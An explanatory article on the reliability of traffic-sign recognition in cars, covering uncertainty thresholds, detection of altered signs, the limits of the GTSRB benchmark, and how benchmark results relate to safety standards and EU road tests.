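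If such a detector is not trained to resist tampering, an attacker can also make it reject signs that the car would otherwise read correctly. *HALO* (2025) reports a method that ranked 98.76% of pairs correctly on unaltered images but only 4.75% after small pixel changes made GTSRB signs look foreign. The paper's own method, trained to resist such changes, still ranked 98.32% correctly.

### What the car does with a doubtful reading

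Rejecting doubtful readings lowers the error rate but leaves the car with fewer readings to use. The results from Groß and colleagues show how large this trade-off can be. The table assumes that the error rate in their lowest-uncertainty group is exactly 0.72%, the upper limit.

| Per 1,000 readings | Accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 56 | 0 |
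| Accept only the lowest-uncertainty group | 659 | 5 | 290 |

The stricter rule avoids 51 errors by rejecting 341 readings. It is worthwhile if a wrong reading does more than 341/51, or about 6.7, times as much harm as a missing one. More generally, if a wrong reading costs *H* and a rejected one costs *R*, the car should reject a reading when its chance of error *u* satisfies

$$u\,H > R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u > \frac{R}{H}.$$

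The effect of rejecting a reading depends on what the car does next. Keeping the last limit is harmless if the new sign repeats it, but if the limit drops from 50 to 30, the display will still show 50. Using the map works for most permanent signs but fails at new roadworks. Alerting the driver helps if alerts are rare and the driver can still see the sign. Slowing down protects against a missed lower limit, but on a motorway it creates a risk from the traffic behind. While the sign is still far away, the car can usually wait for a closer picture.

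The best action also depends on which signs the reading could represent. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a language model that checks the output of driving software. When a sign's label changed from "stop" to a speed limit within a short distance, the model recommended using the first reading and preparing to stop, as the safer choice. This makes sense for stop signs, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than driving into a junction without stopping. Always using the first reading would work badly in fog, where the first readings are the least reliable.

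A car can also keep several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) applies it to hazards on the road. Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled calibration images and, for each one, subtracts the probability the network assigned to the correct class from one. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. If that is 0.9, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 10%. A blurred sign with 55% for "80" and 40% for "30" gives the set {30, 80}, and the car can apply the limit of 30 as a precaution.

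The 95% guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A foggy image is not exchangeable with 999 clear ones, so conformal prediction has the same weakness as ordinary calibration.

### Altered signs in clear weather

Suppose someone alters a 30 sign in Mannheim on a dry day so that the classifier reads it as 80. The car is within its scope and the rain sensor detects no rain, so the basic wrapper in the example above would still report an error limit of 0.2%. That limit may be right for ordinary signs, but the calibration data contained no altered ones.

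Comparing successive readings helps only if the attack works intermittently. In a simulated drive in perfect weather, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that the predictions for an altered stop sign were inconsistent at the distances that matter most. But in one of the infrared tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 162 of 163 video frames from a moving car. A wrapper that relies on agreement would probably rate that answer as very safe. High confidence doesn't show that a reading is correct either. *Rogue Signs* (2018) reports that a network classified an altered logo as a "no passing" sign with a confidence of 1.0.

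Detecting tampering therefore needs a different kind of test. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, change the brightness of each picture and classify it again, because computed stickers tend to lose their effect when the brightness changes. If *p* and *p*′ are the class probabilities before and after, the method calculates

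$$D = \min\left(\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p'_c},\; \sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}\right)$$

and flags the picture if *D* exceeds a threshold, 0.43 for one of their networks. If the probabilities of two classes change from 80% and 20% to 30% and 70%, *D* is about 0.53 and the method flags the picture. A change from 95% and 5% to 90% and 10% gives only 0.02. A majority vote over the frames then decides whether someone has altered the sign.

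The researchers filmed American signs with and without stickers computed by Eykholt's method. The table shows the percentage of frames the detector labelled correctly for the network trained on American signs.

| Sign | Unaltered, one frame | Unaltered, all frames so far | Altered, one frame | Altered, all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 87.4 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| 35 mph | 85.4 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
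| Yield | 92.6 | 100 | 86.3 | 83.3 |

Voting helped in five of the six cases. It made detection of the altered yield sign worse, probably because the detector failed in long runs of frames. The team tested the GTSRB-trained network only on American stop signs, and a competing detector did slightly better there. With the American network, that competing detector had recognised only 11.2% of the altered 35 mph frames when it used every frame up to that point, so success on one sign is weak evidence of success on another.

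False alarms are the larger practical problem because altered signs are rare. If one sign in 10,000 were altered and the 35 mph results applied to whole signs, then among a million signs the detector would catch 98 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 14,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 140 would be genuine, so an alarm could justify checking the map but would hardly justify braking.

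Another approach compares two networks with different tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* scores how well a network that draws boxes around objects agrees with one that traces their outlines. The average score was 0.91 on clean street images and at most 0.1 when an attack targeted one network. When an attack targeted both networks and also tried to make them agree, the average rose to 0.52, but the clean image still scored higher than the attacked one in about 95% of pairs. Most of these tests altered image files, although the researchers also report detecting a physical attack on a traffic sign in real time. The method suits attacks that hide a sign or make a false one appear, but it could catch a 30 misread as an 80 only if both networks read the number.

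Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for their own infrared attack, which adds many small shapes to the picture of a sign. The detector counts the shapes and rejects the picture if it finds too many. It stopped nearly all attacks when the camera stood still, but about a quarter succeeded when the camera was in a moving car. The researchers suggest that distant signs were too small for the software to separate the shapes reliably.

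## Can a benchmark result support a safety claim?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use GTSRB results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer's classifier scores 99.71%, matching the best result on the official leaderboard, and has also done well on altered copies of the test images. The manufacturer concludes that its cars will misread signs too rarely to pose an unacceptable risk.

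At its strongest, this argument has six premises:

1. The test images represent the signs that the car will meet.
2. They are numerous and independent enough to support the claimed error rate.
3. Simulated fog, dirt and camera faults affect the classifier as real ones do.
4. All errors are equally serious, so a single rate measures the danger.
5. If the classifier reads cropped images correctly, the whole system reads signs correctly.
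6. Anyone who tampers with a sign stays within the limits tested.

None of these holds as it stands, but for most of them a defender can offer a weaker version that is still useful.

### What ten hours of daytime video leave out

GTSRB's organisers filmed in Germany in March, October and November 2010, in daylight and with one camera, so the test set has no signs lit by headlamps or half hidden by midsummer leaves. It also can't show how the classifier would perform with another manufacturer's lens, sensor and image processor.

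The organisers labelled 2,416 signs, and their two filters removed 688 of them, or 28%, leaving 1,728. The filter on class size removed at most 216, because each of the 27 discarded classes had at most eight tracks of sufficient length. The filter on track length removed at least 472, about a fifth of all the labelled signs, because their tracks had fewer than 30 images, or less than 1.2 seconds of video. The EU rules on speed assistance require a correct reading after a clear view of one second, so some signs that a car must read by law were in view too briefly to be included in GTSRB.

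If *s* is the share of signs removed, the error rate on all the signs is

$$e = (1-s)\,e_{\text{kept}} + s\,e_{\text{removed}}.$$

The benchmark measures the error rate only on the signs that were kept. If a classifier misread 0.29% of those signs and a hypothetical 5% of the removed ones, its overall error rate would be 1.6%, more than five times the published figure.

A GTSRB score also doesn't reflect errors on signs that the benchmark leaves out. GTSRB has classes for speed limits of 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h, but none for 40, which some German towns use. A classifier trained only on these classes can't output "40", so it mislabels every 40 km/h sign.

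The test is harder than driving in other ways. It includes signs only 15 pixels wide, which a car can ignore until it gets closer, and each image must be classified on its own. Short tracks, or short series of images of one sign, aren't necessarily difficult, since a car also produces them when it passes large, clear signs at high speed. These points are a reasonable defence of the score for daytime driving in Germany, but not for night driving or 40 km/h signs, because the test has no images of either.

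### Newer and larger datasets

Zhao and colleagues compiled TS-1M, a worldwide collection published in 2026, from earlier datasets and other public sources. The table compares it with some of the other datasets they list.

| Dataset | Origin of the signs | Year | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 2011 | 43 | 51,839 |
| TT100K | China | 2016 | 127 | 30,000 |
| RTSD | Russia | 2016 | 106 | 105,509 |
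| DFG | Slovenia | 2019 | 200 | 13,239 |
| MTSD | Worldwide | 2020 | 313 | 206,388 |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | 2026 | 454 | 1,267,558 |

The total for TS-1M includes altered copies, which enlarged the collection by about 30%, so it has roughly 975,000 original images.

The researchers used the collection to test how well classifiers recognise signs from a country missing from their training data. For the test on GTSRB, they trained 19 models without any German images. The best model reached 95.0% accuracy, and its error rate was about 17 times that of the leaderboard's best entry, which had been trained on German signs.

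Unfamiliar signs may not explain all of that gap. Seventeen of the 19 models scored between 93.9% and 95.0%, although their designs differed greatly. Their similar error rates probably have a common cause, such as German classes with few counterparts elsewhere or labels that didn't match after the merger. Scores varied far more on Polish signs, where ResNet-50 scored 84.6% and CLIP 97.2%.

TS-1M also shows that accuracy can be much lower on rare signs than overall. ResNet-50 classified 92.6% of all test images correctly, but only 83.8% in classes with fewer than 40 test images. CLIP's accuracy fell much less, from 95.3% to 92.9%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers kept each photograph with its altered copies when dividing the data into training and test sets, but don't describe doing the same for all photographs of one physical sign. This problem doesn't affect the German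 test, which excluded all of GTSRB from training.

The field experiment mentioned in the paper's title demonstrated mapping but did not measure accuracy. The team drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 recognised signs on a map, with a written rule for each. Even if every label had been right, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 8.4%, by the formula used earlier for GTSRB.

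A larger dataset such as TS-1M can therefore fill many of GTSRB's gaps in countries, sign classes and weather. But TS-1M is a collection of whatever images were available, so its proportions of night scenes, fog and rare signs may not match what a particular car encounters.

### How many signs a low error rate requires

A system could read all 421 of GTSRB's test signs correctly and still have an error rate of 0.7%. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car misreads no more than one sign in 10,000 hours of driving. If the car passes 20 signs an hour, that is one error in 200,000 signs. The manufacturer would need to test about three times as many signs, or 600,000, without an error, and collecting them would take 30,000 hours of driving.

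The classifier doesn't have to meet the safety target alone if the car also checks signs against a map. If the camera misreads one sign in 140, the map is wrong about one in 100, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one sign in 14,000. A modest benchmark result could then help support a strong safety claim about the combined system.

It is doubtful that the map and the camera fail independently at new roadworks, where the car most needs them to. The map still has the old limit, and the temporary sign may be dirty or partly hidden. The car also needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. In the introduction to its rules, the European Commission says that an actual sign with a number should always take precedence over other information in the car. A car that follows this principle can't simply let the map overrule a suspicious camera reading.

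### Simulated conditions and their frequency

Earlier sections compared simulated and natural disturbances, and found that simulated darkness in particular is a poor substitute for night. But even a perfect simulation would provide only half of what the argument needs. If *P* is the share of signs that a car meets under condition *k*, and *e* is its error rate there, the overall error rate is

$$e = \sum_k P_k\,e_k.$$

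If 1% of signs are in fog and the classifier misreads 20% of them, fog adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. That is about two-thirds of the published error rate of 0.29%. A test on altered images can estimate how often the classifier misreads signs in fog, but the share of signs in fog has to come from weather records and traffic data. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that several objectives of ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, require or recommend this kind of statistical information.

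A simulation doesn't have to be accurate to support a safety claim if someone has checked that it is harsher than reality. In the Florence experiments on camera faults, the simulation was too harsh in some ways and too mild in others, so nobody could tell whether the result was a conservative estimate.

### Errors that differ in harm

In a car that only warns its driver, reading a 30 sign as an 80 is usually worse than reading an 80 sign as a 30. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* notes that overestimating a limit can be dangerous, while underestimating it can frustrate drivers. If the car controls its own speed, underestimating the limit can be dangerous too.

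If *H* is the harm from reading sign *i* as sign *j*, the expected harm per sign is

$$R = \sum_{i \neq j} P(i)\,P(j \mid i)\,H(i \to j).$$

The official score treats all errors as equally harmful, in effect setting every *H* to one. Suppose two classifiers each make 37 errors and so score 99.71%. The first mistakes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign 30 times and an 80 for a 30 seven times. The second mistakes a 30 for an 80 seven times and an 80 for a 30 30 times. If mistaking a 30 for an 80 is ten times as harmful as the opposite error, the first classifier's total harm is 307 and the second's is 100.

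Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, tried to identify the "critical" confusions of a GTSRB classifier without using any test images. With 43 classes, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. For each class, the researchers collected the network's scores on the training images and modelled them as a cloud of points with a certain centre and spread. They then measured the distance *d* between every two clouds and calculated the network's vulnerability to confusing classes *a* and *b* as

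$$v(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{d_{\max}}.$$

Classes with heavily overlapping clouds get a value near one. The researchers rated vulnerability as high for the top quarter of confusions, low for the bottom quarter and moderate for the rest.

The prediction worked well. The network misread 388 of 10,000 test images, and 284 of these errors, or 73%, were in the top quarter. Only one was in the bottom quarter. Adding noise roughly doubled the errors to 788, but 72% were still in the top quarter. An engineer could use the method to decide which pairs of signs need more training images.

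But a "critical" confusion here is a likely one, not necessarily a harmful one. The distance between two clouds is the same in both directions, so misreading a 30 sign as 80 gets the same value as misreading an 80 sign as 30. A safety analysis would have to combine this ranking with an estimate of the harm from each confusion.

*When and How Severely* (2026) considers the severity of failures in a related problem, the effect of sensor noise on software that plans a car's path. Two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the path while one causes severe failures more often, so the paper gives them different safety ratings. It also proposes a separate noise limit for each driving scenario, because a single limit was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios tested.

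The plain error rate gives some evidence about safety because every dangerous confusion is also an error, so the total number of errors is an upper limit on the number of dangerous ones. A classifier with 37 errors in the test set can't have made more than 37 dangerous ones. That limit is weak for individual signs, however. If all 37 errors fell in the largest class, the classifier would misread 4.9% of that class's 750 images.

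### From a cropped sign to a whole car

A car has to find a sign, decide whether it applies and combine several readings before it can display the speed limit. Stallkamp and colleagues mention a 2010 system for 48 types of sign that got 85.3% right overall, although its classifier's error rate was below 9%. If both figures refer to the same signs, the other steps must have caused more than 5.7 of the 14.7 percentage points of error.

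The rest of the system can also correct the classifier's errors, so the crop score may understate how well the complete system performs. Voting removes occasional errors, a map can fill in a missed sign, and memory can retain a sign that an attack hides, though it can also retain a false reading. A crop score alone can't show which of these effects is larger. Researchers would need to test the complete system, or at least replay the classifier's successive outputs through the software that follows it.

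### Attackers beyond the tested limits

Attackers don't have to stay within the limits of a robustness test. A guarantee against one small sticker, for example, doesn't cover a long shadow or an infrared lamp.

The best reply is that tampering is rare and that a safety case can include an estimate of how rare. This is more convincing for graffiti than for deliberate attacks, because past frequency is a poor guide once someone publishes a pattern that works. A deliberate attack can also make every car with the same software misread the same sign. Random misreadings may affect a few dozen of 10,000 such cars passing an ordinary speed-limit sign, but if someone alters the sign so that the software always misreads it, all 10,000 get the same wrong limit.

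The manufacturer can still make a narrower claim, such as "no single sticker up to this size changes the reading of these images", and add other measures against larger changes. It then has to state the remaining risk and not assume that attackers will stay within the tested limit.

### One misreading in 17 hours

It is tempting to turn a benchmark score directly into a rate per hour. At an error rate of 0.29% per image and 20 signs an hour, the calculation is

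$$20 \times 0.0029 = 0.058 \text{ misreadings per hour},$$

or one in about 17 hours. This assumes that the car reads each sign from exactly one image, and that the images on the road are as difficult as those in the test set. The next table shows what happens if these assumptions change.

| Assumption | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| One image per sign, 0.29% errors | One misreading in 17 hours |
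| Vote over five images, 0.29% errors, all independent | One in about 205,000 hours |
| Errors persist through the whole approach, 5% of signs affected | One an hour |

In the second row, the probability that at least three of the five readings are wrong is about 10 × 0.0029³, or 0.000024%. This is far too low because real errors aren't independent. The 5% in the third row is close to the lowest error rate on GTSRB without German training images, and may be too high for a car trained on local signs. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two, and the benchmark score doesn't narrow the range much.

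These figures are rates of misreading, not hazard rates, which count only dangerous situations. Some misreadings don't affect the car, and the driver notices others. If one misreading in three set too high a limit and the driver failed to correct one in ten of those, the first row would become one uncorrected high limit in about 520 hours. Many of those would still be harmless on an empty road. But the calculation leaves out the signs the detector missed, which can be just as dangerous as misreadings.

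### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A classifier that misreads a foggy sign may have no such fault, because the computer carried out every calculation correctly. ISO 21448:2022 covers these cases. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that this standard concerns unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can be incomplete requirements or technical limitations of the system.

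The ultimate goal of ISO 21448, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* quotes it, is an argument that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low". The standard sets no required accuracy. The manufacturer has to work towards the goal during design and testing, and after the cars are on the road.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the 2019 edition divided all possible events into four groups by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to discover unknown unsafe events and then make the known ones safe. A GTSRB test can help with both. If it reveals that a classifier fails on overexposed priority-road signs, the problem becomes known, and a second test can show whether new training images have helped. But GTSRB tests can't show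 that few unknown problems remain, because those may involve conditions that the benchmark lacks. The same paper argues that machine learning needs quantitative requirements as well as the qualitative methods of ISO 26262.

A manufacturer could limit its claim to the benchmark's conditions, such as German roads in daylight. This is legitimate, since ISO 21448 uses the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that safety then has to include enforcing those limits. A car whose safety case covers only daylight would have to detect dusk reliably and then stop relying on its sign reader.

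Two further documents apply to the whole safety case. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends the approach of the two ISO standards to AI in road vehicles, including how data are selected and maintained and how to argue that the AI system is safe enough. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, but sets no pass mark for road performance. A manufacturer can cite a benchmark result under either document if it also justifies the inference from that result to performance on the road.

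### The EU's test on real roads

The EU rules on speed assistance set a pass mark, although for a much more limited function than self-driving. The version that has applied since September 2023 requires the car to determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. The car may use its map as well as its camera.

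The rules cover a wider range of conditions than GTSRB in some respects. They apply by day and night and to the signs of every member state, including electronic signs. The manufacturer must identify difficult situations in the member states and document how the system deals with them. It must also ensure that the required reliability lasts for at least 14 years after the car's manufacture, and provide free map updates for the first seven years. But the rules exclude bad weather and damaged or covered signs, as the first section explained. The Commission calls speed assistance a "best-effort" system and leaves the driver responsible.

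Measuring accuracy by distance can hide errors where the limit changes. Suppose a 100 km drive includes 40 changes of limit, and the car gets ten of them wrong for 500 m each. It displays the wrong limit for 5 km and scores 95% by distance, but it gets 75% of the changes right. Short stretches with their own limit are common near schools and roadworks, where the correct limit matters a lot.

Thatcham Research found this pattern when it tested three cars on British roads. The British transport body IOTA reports that the worst car had the correct speed limit for 91.3% of the distance but for only 74.3% of the changes in limit. Auto Express identifies that car as an MG ZS. The best car had the correct limit for 98.39% of the distance and 90.3% of the changes, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The worst car's overall distance score was above the EU's 90% threshold, though this doesn't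 show how it would do on an official route.

The best car got nearly 10% of events wrong, more than 30 times the error rate of 0.29% per image on GTSRB. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an event may involve a map error or a speed limit without a number, and the cars and classifiers differ. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to treat a score on cropped images as an estimate of what drivers see.

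Until 2025, Euro NCAP also tested cars on a route of only 100 km. The new tests cover about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, which notes that Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance of the 2024 MG ZS "adequate". A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024) included driving by day and night, and awarded separate points for more than 80% accuracy by distance and more than 80% by event. On Thatcham's figures, the worst car would have earned the distance points but not the event points. *Vehicle Assistance* (2026) shows that Euro NCAP has since revised the protocol, so the current thresholds may differ.

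Road tests also have limits. Euro NCAP's (2025) protocol for trucks uses a road test as an independent check on the manufacturer's evidence, and states that the test isn't meant to provide statistically significant evidence of performance across Europe. A 2,000 km drive is much closer to real use than GTSRB, but it includes few examples of rare signs and perhaps no dense fog.

### What a benchmark is good for

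GTSRB is better suited to comparing classifiers than to proving that a car is safe. Anyone can download it, train a classifier and repeat a published experiment at little cost. Road tests are expensive, traffic and weather change between runs, and manufacturers rarely publish the details. If two teams use the same images and training data, a difference between their results is much easier to interpret.

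A fixed test is also useful during development. An engineer can run it after every software change and notice within minutes that a new version confuses 30 and 80 speed-limit signs more often. Making the same comparison on the road would take many hours, and the engineer might never get to test both versions on the same sign in the same light.

The benchmark may be most valuable in a safety case for showing that a claim is false. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a classifier withstands every small sticker, in any position and on any image, even if the test set doesn't represent European roads. Berghoff and colleagues found small stickers that caused errors on about two thirds of the images their self-trained model had read correctly, which refutes any general claim that the model resists stickers. If they had found none, other stickers or other signs might still have caused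 errors.

Whether a benchmark error refutes a safety claim depends on the exact claim. If a manufacturer claims only that its car displays the right limit in 95% of cases, one misread image doesn't contradict the claim, because a later image or the map may correct the error. But a single legible 30 sign that the classifier classifies as 80 refutes the claim that it reads every legible 30 sign correctly.
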